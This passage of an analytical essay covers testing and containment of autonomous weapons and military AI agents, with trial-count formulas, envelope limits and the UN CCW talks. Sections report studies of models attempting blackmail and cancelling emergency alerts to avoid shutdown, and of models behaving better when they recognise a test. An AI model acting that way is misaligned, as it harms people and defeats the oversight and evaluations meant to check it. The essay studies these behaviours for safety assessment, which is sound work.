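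A narrow envelope also makes a representative sample much easier to get, because testers can study one valley's traffic and fly there, whereas they might be unable to sample a whole continent's roads. It may also reduce *p*, since a weapon that never flies at dusk can't make mistakes that happen only at dusk.

The saving is greatest when the authority wants evidence about each condition separately, so that it can see bad results in towns even when results in the desert are good. Suppose testers distinguish day from night, dry weather from rain, and open country from towns. That makes eight combinations, which require 48,000 trials at 6,000 each. If the envelope excludes night and rain, two combinations remain, and 12,000 trials are enough.

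Developers of automated cars have turned this idea into a method. They declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, such as road types, weather and speeds. They then list the skills a car needs in that domain, such as giving way to pedestrians, and test them in scenarios sampled from it. Richard and colleagues suggest that testers of military command software could do something similar and report how much of a declared operational space their tests had covered. They say this would be more difficult, because the conditions of a military campaign are harder to specify in advance than weather and road types, and because a campaign has an enemy.

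A design domain is also most useful when the system can detect that it is leaving the domain. A car with a rain sensor can slow down and pull over when a storm begins. The loitering weapon can measure light and cloud, but it needs a classifier to recognize "roads without civilian traffic", and that classifier needs testing too.

Software can generate the test scenarios from a written envelope. Tuan and Sanyal do this for business agents by creating at least two cases for each regulation, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If a rule has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 level at which American banks must report a transaction, they add cases just above and below it. A military version could place vehicles just inside and outside a no-fire area, or vary their shape so that some barely fit the target profile and others barely fall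 outside it.

Such cases expose specific faults well, but they don't give a value for *p*. The tests deliberately include a higher proportion of cases near a threshold than real use does, so the proportion an agent gets wrong isn't its failure rate in service. The method's advantage over simply prompting a language model to write scenarios disappeared once Tuan and Sanyal corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

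They also propose that agents with more autonomy should pass more scenarios at a higher standard. Agents that only make suggestions would face the least demanding tests. They present this as a design rule, not a finding. It is a sensible default, but it would give the lightest testing to the government's crisis adviser, which only makes suggestions but has the largest *H* of any system considered so far.

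### When trials stop resembling use

The formula depends on trials being representative, the system staying the same, and testers recognizing harmful choices. All three conditions are harder to meet in war.

Enemies choose some of the inputs. Suppose a certain arrangement of heat sources on a roof always makes the weapon mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, and that it occurs by chance on one flight in a million. Testers running 60,000 random trials would have about a 6% chance of seeing it even once. An enemy who discovers it can produce it on every flight, perhaps to waste weapons or to cause an atrocity that can be filmed. This raises *p* from one in a million to almost one without any change to the weapon.

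Testers can respond by red-teaming, which means searching for the worst inputs instead of sampling typical ones. Red-teaming is the right way to find such weaknesses, but a search that finds nothing doesn't yield an upper bound on *p*, because nobody knows how the searchers' efforts compare with the enemy's. A supplier should therefore report sampled trials and red-teaming separately.

Conditions can also change without enemy action. If testers fly in summer and the war continues into winter, the same vehicles will look different against snow. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that in 1993 nobody could test a program in one environment and use the standard models to predict its reliability in another. The envelope may not reflect the change, because the box and the one-hour limit are the same in January as in July.

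Systems also change in service. If the supplier retrains the weapon's software on new pictures, the 60,000 flights are evidence about the old version. Some of that evidence probably still applies, but how much depends on how similar the two versions are, which also needs testing. An army can freeze the software to keep its evidence valid, but this leaves known weaknesses for the enemy to exploit.

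Harmful choices are fairly easy to recognize when a weapon aims at a bus on a test range. They are much harder to recognize when a targeting aid leaves a command post off its list or writes a misleading summary, because someone has to work out what a good list or summary would have been. If reviewers miss half the aid's mistakes, 60,000 proposals with no mistakes found are only as strong evidence as 30,000 would be if reviewers caught every mistake.

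### Testing software agents for command

Software agents built on language models weaken these assumptions further. Richard and colleagues examined the problem in August 2026 for agents used in command and control, the work of directing forces. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They worked out which assumptions about the system under test each practice depends on, and interviewed about a dozen specialists for context. They identified eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them. Most of the examples in the table come from their hypothetical scenarios.

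| What testers assume | How a command agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack are both "reassignments", but the second leaves troops exposed |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems and tools are fixed before deployment | An ally's system joins the network after the tests |
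| Repeated trials are independent results from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so two staffs with the same problem can get different plans |
| Test results remain valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and a sensible adjustment looks the same as a misreading of the commander's intent |
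| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents planning supply, strikes and reconnaissance each produce a valid plan, but assume different troop positions |
| An operator can supervise the system | The agent produces recommendations faster than staff can review them |

The formula *n* ≥ 3*H*/*T* relies most directly on the assumption about repeated trials. If testers run 600 scenarios 100 times each, they have 60,000 results but only 600 situations. The repetitions show how much the agent varies within a scenario, but provide little evidence about other situations.

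Testing components separately can also be badly misleading, because components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Together, they produced unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a command system going wrong by itself.

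Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that such a system behaves well. They think narrower claims could still be supported if the methods mature:

- The agent can be trusted in a delimited role and context, such as planning supplies for one operation.
- Testers can recognize an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
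- The agent's variation from run to run stays within a measured range.

The limited role and the explicit rules are forms of containment, so the review gives containment a substantial part in any safety case. The other two claims need behavioural evidence. Testers measure variation by repeating the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory. Checking sequences of steps is harder, because people can't read them all and the models that testers use as judges are unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, in which none did well on every kind of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false positives by up to 90%.

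Some of the evidence can come only from use. An army could keep a frozen copy of the agent it approved, feed it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its answers with those of the fielded agent, whose memory has grown. Richard and colleagues propose that approvals should expire under defined conditions, and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The review has limits, most of which Richard and colleagues acknowledge. They inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. They chose the interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the methods they propose come from preprints, and nobody has tried those methods in command and control. They also largely left human supervision out of their search for solutions, which is a serious gap for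 systems whose main safeguard is an officer's approval.

The American programme Agent Network makes these questions pressing. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's) *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced its launch in June 2026. The programme's agents are meant to give commanders options "within seconds", and CDAO, the Pentagon office in charge, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, and the contractors include Palantir, which already supplies the Maven targeting software.

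The announcement makes a containment argument when it says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, which suggests that the department doesn't consider the limit enough by itself. But it gives no error rate, number of trials or tolerable level of harm, so outsiders can't tell what result would count as a failure.

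Richard and colleagues use Agent Network as an example of a commitment whose value depends on the argument connecting test results to behaviour in the field. They don't claim to have found a fault in it. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is some evidence about the department's ability to monitor its agents, but weak evidence about Agent Network in particular, because the official works outside the programme and was describing agents across the department, many of which staff can build for themselves. It is still a warning about plans that move part of the testing into service, because those plans depend on that kind of tracking.

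### Misuse of permitted access

Most of the failures considered so far are mistakes. An agent might also use its permissions for a harmful purpose that nobody gave it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether 16 language models from several developers would do this.

In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and has a harmless business goal. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The models had permission to read and send email, so a monitor that checked only access rights would have allowed every message.

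In another scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model can cancel emergency alerts, an authority the company gave it to deal with false alarms. This is closer to a military system, since a warning aid that can suppress false alarms has much the same authority. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, leaving him to die. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

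Lynch and colleagues designed the scenarios to make harm likely. They closed off most of the harmless ways for a model to protect its position, and they put the incriminating facts close together in a short set of emails, whereas a real inbox would contain thousands. They also said they knew of no case of this kind in real use. The percentages therefore can't be used as values of *p* for any deployed system. The experiments do establish, as the third premise of the counter-argument claims, that permission to send email or cancel an alert doesn't determine what a model will use it for.

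Later models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report it published with the model, describes very low rates of misbehaviour in scenarios of this type. Better training probably explains part of this improvement. But Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which many leading models broke constraints or acted deceptively under pressure to achieve a result, and newer generations weren't reliably safer.

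### Tests that a model can recognize

Good results from newer models are also harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Lynch and colleagues found signs of this when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being evaluated.

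The comparison doesn't prove that recognizing the test caused the better behaviour, since whatever made some runs look artificial may also have made blackmail less likely. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 came closer to testing the cause. That model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, harmful behaviour increased modestly in some scenarios. Recognition therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement.

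Models can often tell tests from real use even when nobody has told them beforehand to look for clues. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which came from tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Those models are now more than a year old, and more capable ones may do better.

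The effect on the number of trials can be large. Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of its trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials provide evidence about real use, so testers need

*n* ≥ 3*H* / (*T*(1 − *r*))

If the model recognizes 90% of trials as tests (*r* = 90%), the 60,000 trials become 600,000, and if it recognizes all of them, no number of trials is enough. Testers also have to know *r*, and they can't measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested, because it may recognize a test without saying so.

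This concern applies mainly to language models, such as the crisis adviser or the agents in Agent Network. A loitering weapon's image classifier has no general knowledge of military testing. It can still fail in a similar way if its training pictures all came from one test range, because it may have learned to rely on the range's pale soil or straight roads. It would then do well in further trials there and worse over a real town.

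The best remedy for both systems is to make the trial as similar as possible to real use. An army can run a targeting aid in shadow mode, sending its proposals to reviewers instead of officers. If the aid runs on live intelligence, its inputs contain no invented names or unusually tidy evidence. This works well for decisions that arise every day but poorly for a nuclear crisis, because there is little live data and almost any realistic rehearsal will resemble the war games and exercises in the model's training data.

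## Shrinking the envelope by area, time, target and firepower

A supplier who can't run enough realistic trials can try to reduce the number required. They need *n* ≥ 3*H*/*T* trials, where *H* is the worst harm the envelope permits and *T* is the tolerable level of harm. Lowering *H* lowers the number needed, and the requirement disappears once *H* is no greater than *T*. A defender of containment can therefore propose that, if the first envelope permits a disaster, the commander should cut the area, time, targets and firepower until even the worst remaining choice is tolerable.

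Restricting the system's area, time, targets and firepower is sound in principle, and a clock, a map or a smaller missile load can enforce most of these restrictions. Some of them reduce the worst harm the system can do, but others only make that harm less likely, and testers still have to demonstrate that it is less likely.

### What determines the worst damage

Scharre divides damage potential into factors a commander can examine separately. One is inherent hazard, the harm a wrong action could do given the weapon and its surroundings. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs has a higher inherent hazard than one armed with a taser. Other things being equal, a weapon that targets people is also more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars.

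The delay before correction is the time between the start of a failure and the moment a person can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, a supervised one continues unless somebody intervenes, and nobody can stop a fully autonomous one until its task ends. A supervisor with a stop button must still realize that something is wrong before using it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and its indicator light failed, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the valve was open.

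The remaining factors are the speed of attacks, the ammunition on board and the weapon's reach. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of weapons with a quadcopter carrying a pistol. For a single system, the factors combine roughly as

worst damage = *h* × (the smallest of *m*, *r* × *t* and *k*)

Here *h* is the worst harm from one attack, *m* the number of munitions, *r* the number of attacks per minute, *t* the delay in minutes, and *k* the number of objects within reach. Suppose a faulty missile battery has 16 missiles and launches six a minute into a crowded sky. If its operator needs one minute to stop it, it launches six. If the operator needs three minutes, it launches all 16, and a longer delay adds no more launches.

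The loitering weapon destroys itself when it attacks, so *m* is 1 and the worst damage is *h*. Making a single weapon slower or easier to recall can prevent a wrong attack, but doesn't reduce the harm if the attack happens.

Several weapons of the same type can do more damage together, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had not found the fault, even though the line's location was well known. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at once. Scharre therefore asks militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of a type that is operating at the same time.

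Averages can hide this risk. Suppose a commander uses 50 loitering weapons a day, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. If the errors are independent, there will be one wrong attack every 20 days on average, and three or more on the same day only about once in 50,000 days. If instead the weapons attack the wrong vehicle only in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and affects all of them, the average is the same, but all 50 wrong attacks happen on the same day.

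Launching fewer weapons at a time greatly reduces the harm from a flaw they all share. If the commander sends two and checks what they hit before sending two more, the haze causes two wrong attacks instead of 50. But a weapon without a data link can't report what it hit, so another drone would have to look at the wreckage before the next launch.

### Four weapons that attack radars

In 2016, Scharre compared two existing munitions and two hypothetical drones that could all use the same sensor and software to home in on enemy radars.

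| Weapon | Who selects the radar | Time available for searching | Wrong targets before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator, before launch | About four and a half minutes of flight | At most one per launch |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon | More than two and a half hours | At most one per launch |
| Drone that asks for approval | The operator, during the flight | Long, but it must ask before each attack | At most one per approval |
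| Drone that needs no approval | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

If the shared software mistook civilian radars for enemy ones, a HARM could attack one only if it came into the missile's narrow field of view during its few minutes of flight. A Harpy would have far longer to find one and a much wider area to search. The operator could stop launching Harpies but might be unable to recall those already in the air.

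Scharre concludes that the Harpy has a higher damage potential than the HARM even if their warheads are the same size. For a single launch, most of that difference is in the probability of hitting a false target. If the faulty software finds a false target on average once in ten hours of searching (an invented figure), the chance of finding one within *t* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/600), which is less than 1% for the HARM and about 22% for the Harpy. Either weapon destroys one radar. The Harpy's worst outcome is worse only if its longer reach lets it hit something the HARM could not, such as the radar at a crowded airport.

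In a series of launches, a long flight time raises the worst harm because more weapons with the same flaw can be in the air at once. Suppose the operators launch one weapon every five minutes and learn of a mistake only when a weapon strikes. Each HARM would land before the next one left, but 30 Harpies could be in the air before anyone learned what the first had done.

### Tightening the limits on a loitering weapon

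*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the available controls into three kinds. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, produced the report jointly with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, tasks, area, time and effects, and provide ways to deactivate it.
- Controls on the environment keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
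- Controls through human–machine interaction allow a user to supervise the weapon and intervene.

Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining all three. They claim only that such measures can reduce the weapon's unpredictability or at least compensate for it.

The parameters of use are the easiest to tighten. Suppose the commander first plans to send five drones, a reusable version of the loitering weapon with four missiles each, to search a box of 100 square kilometres for an hour. An evacuation convoy could bring 20 buses into the box, and each of the 20 missiles could kill 20 people on a bus, so the worst permitted outcome is 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 deaths. The table shows the effect of tightening one limit at a time while keeping each earlier cut.

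| Limit added | Worst total harm | Chance of a wrong attack on each flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 deaths | Starting level |
| Area cut to 25 square kilometres | 400 | About a quarter, if traffic is evenly spread |
| Flight cut to 15 minutes | 400 | About a sixteenth |
| Military equipment only | 400 | Lower, by an amount that only trials can measure |
| One munition per drone | 100 | Little changed |
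| Two drones in the air | 40 | Unchanged |
| Warhead that can kill at most two people | 4 | Unchanged |

A smaller area lowers the worst harm only when it leaves out the worst thing the weapon could hit. This works well for fixed objects. If the commander redraws the polygon to exclude a chemical plant, the run-time monitor can keep every aim point away from it, whatever the targeting software selects. A bus could still drive into an area a quarter of the size, so the worst harm may stay the same. Even a tiny area doesn't guarantee a small harm. Operators had directed the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia towards a single petrol station.

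Cutting the flight from an hour to 15 minutes reduces the number of vehicles the weapon passes over, but one bus at 13:05 is still enough for the worst case. Time limits reduce the possible harm more when a weapon can fire repeatedly. If each drone needed ten minutes between launches, it could fire two missiles in a 15-minute flight instead of four.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them. In the paper's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying only civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank rarely changes status in that way, so the rule removes one source of error. But the rule depends on the targeting software to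 recognize military equipment, so a simple monitor can't enforce it. The worst case still includes the bus, because the software might label it a tank.

The ICRC would also ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. It has difficulty imagining a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. This ban would prevent the loitering weapon from directly attacking someone walking along the road, but it would not protect the passengers in a vehicle that the software mistook for a military one.

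Only the last three limits in the table reduce the worst harm without depending on what the software recognizes. An inspector can count the munitions and the drones and weigh the explosive. The warhead figure can still be too low, because a small charge that hits a fuel tanker in a queue of cars can kill many more than two people. The commander would have to keep the box away from such places or use the larger number.

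Together, the cuts lower the worst harm per flight from 80 deaths to two. If the tolerable level stays at an average of one death per thousand flights, the number of failure-free trials required falls from 240,000 to 6,000. But two deaths are 2,000 times the tolerable level, so the authority still needs evidence about what the weapon attacks. Limits alone can't meet this standard while people may be within reach of a warhead that can kill even one of them.

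### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits of this kind for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, would have had states limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon could make by itself. It also called for a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects to "minimize the likelihood" of harm to civilians. Those two limits do mainly affect the likelihood of harm.

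The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines the text's definition. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components operating together. The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

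Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, this combination may change from one attack to the next. One drone may find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is free may fire. Limits are harder to set for such a network than for one loitering weapon, because the network's reach and ammunition depend on what is connected at the time. Sari adds that the definition might cover components merely capable of contributing to an autonomous attack. A targeting aid could then fall within it if someone connected it to an autonomous weapon.

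Negotiators removed several requirements in the last days of the UN talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. It says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post investigation, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, which attributes the changes to the American and Russian delegations. According to that account, they also deleted a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets.

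Removing predictability and reliability matters more to the counter-argument than changing the size of a permitted area would, because both are claims about how a weapon behaves. In August the ICRC had praised the draft for requiring that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable, which it considered essential to meaningful human control. The adopted text still appears to need some evidence of how a weapon behaves. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's chair says that its measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. People can hardly understand these without evidence of what the weapon attacks.

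Neither Human Rights Watch nor IANS lists the limits on duration, area and number of attacks among the deletions. This is only weak evidence that the limits were kept, because the Austrian delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Russian delegate said that existing law already applies in full, that he saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

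The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties must agree to any decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

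The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. The talks have so far produced no binding limit on the area, duration or firepower of an autonomous weapon. A commander's limits come from the existing law of war and from national policy, and the United States is revising its policy. IANS reports that the new version of the Pentagon's directive had not appeared by late September.

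### Places without civilians

The second kind of control in the SIPRI–ICRC report can ensure that nobody the weapon could wrongly harm is within its reach. Even a large warhead then can't kill anyone by mistake, whereas a smaller warhead used near such people still could. Scharre gives the sea below the surface as an example of a place where such people are absent.

The claim "No civilians are here" needs its own evidence. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft surveys the kill box at 12:45 and finds no civilian vehicles, and the loitering weapon searches from 13:00 to 14:00. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cover 75 kilometres between the survey and the end of the flight, so for the claim to remain true until 14:00, there must be no bus within that distance by road that might head for the box. If the survey ends five minutes before launch and the flight lasts 15 minutes, the distance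 falls to 20 kilometres. The shorter flight adds more safety here than it did in the table because the commander's information has less time to go out of date.

Surveys also miss civilians. Let *s* be the share of flights on which civilians are present although the survey found none, and let *f* be the chance that the weapon attacks them if they are present. The chance of a harmful choice on a flight is then *s* × *f*. If the worst harm is 20 deaths and the tolerable level is the same, *s* × *f* must not exceed one in 20,000.

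In a pure containment argument, the air force assumes nothing about the weapon's behaviour, so it has to set *f* at 1 and rely entirely on the survey. To show that no more than one clear survey in 20,000 is wrong, it would have to check 60,000 clear surveys against what was really there and find no mistakes. This is the same number of tests it would otherwise have to run on the weapon.

A combination does much better. If 600 checked surveys contain no mistake, *s* is probably below one in 200. If the weapon makes no wrong attack in 300 trials with civilians present, *f* is probably below one in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 20,000. Reaching that limit with a single set of tests would take 60,000 instead of 900, though the combined result deserves slightly less confidence because either estimate could be wrong. The trials of the weapon must use the kinds of case that surveys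 miss. If dust hides a bus from the aircraft and also makes it look like a tank to the weapon, 300 trials in clear air would give far too low a value for *f*.

Physical barriers can provide better evidence that an area is empty than a survey can. A fence around a test range or a guarded gate on the only road into a valley keeps people out as long as somebody maintains it. This evidence remains valid after the supplier retrains the software. In war, though, enemies can undermine it by moving civilians into an area they expect the other side to treat as empty.

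The undersea case is strong because few people are there and a submarine is military by nature. But the weapon must be able to confirm that its target is well below the surface, or the worst case could include hitting a ferry. The area may also contain friendly or neutral submarines, which a map of civilian shipping wouldn't show. In a crisis, the worst permitted target might be a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Sinking it would kill no civilians directly, but the other side might treat the attack as the start of a nuclear war. Scharre's judgement about undersea weapons concerned whether forces could use them lawfully, and he separately lists friendly deaths and unintended escalation among the risks.

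If an undersea weapon waits for weeks, the survey of what was nearby at launch also goes out of date. A ship moving at 20 knots travels 480 nautical miles in a day, so the survey is of little use by the next morning. The force would need an exclusion zone that other ships respected and patrols to confirm that they stayed out.

Close-in defence of a ship has different advantages. A gun or missile launcher targets objects flying low and fast towards the ship, and its radar can measure their height, speed and direction. The system covers a small area, and the crew can switch it off when there is no threat.

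The crew have very little time to correct a mistake once the system starts firing. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. An operator who takes five seconds to recognize a false alarm and a few more to press the button may stop the second burst but probably not the first. The operator's most useful decision is usually whether to turn the system on.

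The worst permitted outcome is then shooting down an aircraft whose flight path resembles a missile's. An airliner at its normal height would be too high to meet the criterion for low flight, but a friendly jet returning to its carrier might meet it. The Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado also relied on criteria for missiles that were too broad. Shells that miss could hit another ship. As another control on the environment, a navy can assign routes that keep its own aircraft and ships clear. It then needs evidence that pilots follow those routes during a battle.

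These residual harms may well be tolerable when an unanswered missile could kill much of the crew. Even then, the case for the system rests partly on recordings and trials showing how often aircraft and missile flight paths overlap. A considerable benefit of the limits is that they make this question narrow enough for testers to answer.

### Judgement when the weapon is activated

Some supporters of autonomous weapons accept that nobody will approve each target and propose that people exercise their judgement earlier. The commander decides where and when to use the weapon, what it may attack and how long it may search, and then activates it with those limits in place. These supporters regard setting the envelope as the human decision to use force.

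This approach has considerable merit. Commanders have always ordered attacks without knowing exactly who would be hit, and a person who chooses a small area and a short time has decided a great deal, though they have approved a category of attacks rather than a single one. Boulanin and colleagues identify this as a core problem. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so users don't know or choose the specific target, time or place when they activate it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about which target the weapon will strike.

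The HARM and the Harpy are both munitions that attack radars. To use a HARM well, the operator needs a particular radar in mind and so can consider whether it stands in a city. A Harpy's operator can judge only in general terms whether attacking radars somewhere in a wide area is worth the likely civilian harm.

A commander who judges a whole area at once can approve attacks that nobody would approve individually. Suppose the area contains ten enemy radars. Nine stand in open country, and the tenth is on the roof of an apartment block, where an attack would kill 30 people. If a Harpy is equally likely to find any of them, each launch causes an expected 30 × 1/10 = 3 deaths. The commander might consider that acceptable for destroying an important radar. The same commander would refuse to fire a HARM at the radar on the apartment block, but by launching the Harpy accepts a one-in-ten chance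 of attacking it.

Drawing the limits more carefully helps only if reconnaissance has found the tenth radar, because the commander can then exclude the block from the area before launch. Boulanin and colleagues say the law requires users to have enough control over a weapon to be reasonably certain of its effects in an attack and to limit them as required. An average of three deaths does not provide that certainty when the attack could kill either nobody or 30 people.

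Judgement at activation is therefore enough when the person activating the weapon would have approved every attack the envelope permits. An area with ten isolated radars and no other transmitters comes close to meeting this condition. When the permitted attacks differ greatly, the person has to predict which of them the weapon will make, and needs evidence of how the weapon behaves to do that.

The commander's judgement can also become outdated. Scharre notes that a Harpy can't return, so launching one is already a decision to use lethal force. But a reusable drone could go on patrol before any fighting begins. If it were armed and needed no approval to attack, the people who sent it might have delegated to it the decision to start a war. A commander who activated it at a calm moment would have judged a situation that no longer existed when it fired.

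One remedy is to make activation expire quickly. The drone could need a new signal from its commander every 15 minutes and disarm itself if none came. A simple monitor can enforce that rule, and the commander regularly gets a chance to reconsider. But the rule requires a working radio link, so an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming the signal.

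## Shrinking the set of options the system may choose from

Limiting a weapon's operating area, running time and firepower until it is harmless can also make it useless. A supplier can instead keep the mission the same and narrow the options the system may choose from. People can approve every target beforehand, or limit a decision aid to a few fixed answers. Engineers can restrict the software to actions that trusted officers have taken, or make it hold back when its estimates are uncertain.

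### Targets approved in advance

Suppose the loitering weapon may attack only two bridges, a fuel depot, a radar and a command post. The commander's staff approved these five objects at 09:00. In the afternoon the weapon flies out, finds which of them it can see through the cloud, and attacks one. The list consists of coordinates, so a run-time monitor can enforce it. If the commander would accept any of the five strikes at any point in the flight, the software's choice among them doesn't affect safety, and nobody has to test how it chooses. Staff need evidence that each object is what they think it is, and engineers need evidence that the weapon hits where it aims. Both kinds of evidence remain valid after the supplier retrains the targeting software, so the containment argument largely succeeds in this case.

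A list of approved targets can still permit grave harm. Refugees may later be crossing a bridge that was empty when staff approved it. Strikes may also be acceptable individually but not together. If a town has only two bridges, for example, destroying both would trap the people there. Two weapons without a radio link could destroy both while keeping to the list, if each picked a different bridge. Staff could prevent this by listing only one bridge, but only if they foresaw the problem.

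Coordinates don't help with a target that moves. Suppose a drone films a lorry with a rocket launcher leaving a farm, and staff approve that lorry as a target. The weapon has to recognize it, and a simple monitor can't check whether it has. If 40 similar lorries are on the road and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly matched, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The approved lorry is in effect a very narrow target profile, so testers have to measure the software's error rate.

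### Short answers

Designers could restrict the targeting aid in a similar way by removing its ranked list and summaries. An officer would send it a picture of a vehicle and ask whether the vehicle is military, and the aid could answer only yes or no.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a more general version of this restriction in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They use the term "Oracle AI" for a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They were concerned with a future system far more intelligent than people, and found that controlling it would present considerable challenges even if it could only answer questions.

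An aid that can only answer yes or no can't write a misleading summary or a persuasive argument for a bad strike. It is also easier to test, because a reviewer who knows what the vehicle was can immediately mark an answer right or wrong.

An aid limited to one-word answers can still decide a strike. If the crew fires whenever it answers yes, a wrong yes can kill 20 people on a bus. The worst permitted harm, *H*, depends on what people do after reading the answer, so shortening the answer doesn't reduce the number of trials required by *n* ≥ 3*H*/*T*.

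The aid can also choose a target through several short answers, without ever proposing one. An officer might ask whether a fighter is in the northern half of a city, then whether he is in the eastern half of that, and so on. Each yes or no can halve the possibilities, so 20 answers can single out one house among 2²⁰, or just over a million.

A bare "yes" also gives the officer no reasoning to check, so testers still need to measure both the aid's error rate and the share of its wrong answers that officers act on.

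Removing an option can lower *H* without providing any evidence about the model. In the border war, suppose the language model advising the government may choose only one of five options: wait, telephone the other side, put forces on alert, jam the enemy's radar, or strike an airbase. If staff delete the airbase strike, the model can no longer recommend it, whatever it would have chosen.

Each remaining option is safe only in some situations. Waiting, for example, is sensible after a false alarm but disastrous if missiles are on their way. Four options and 100 kinds of crisis make 400 combinations, and the restricted set allows all of them. Testers have to observe what the system picks to find out whether it avoids the disastrous ones.

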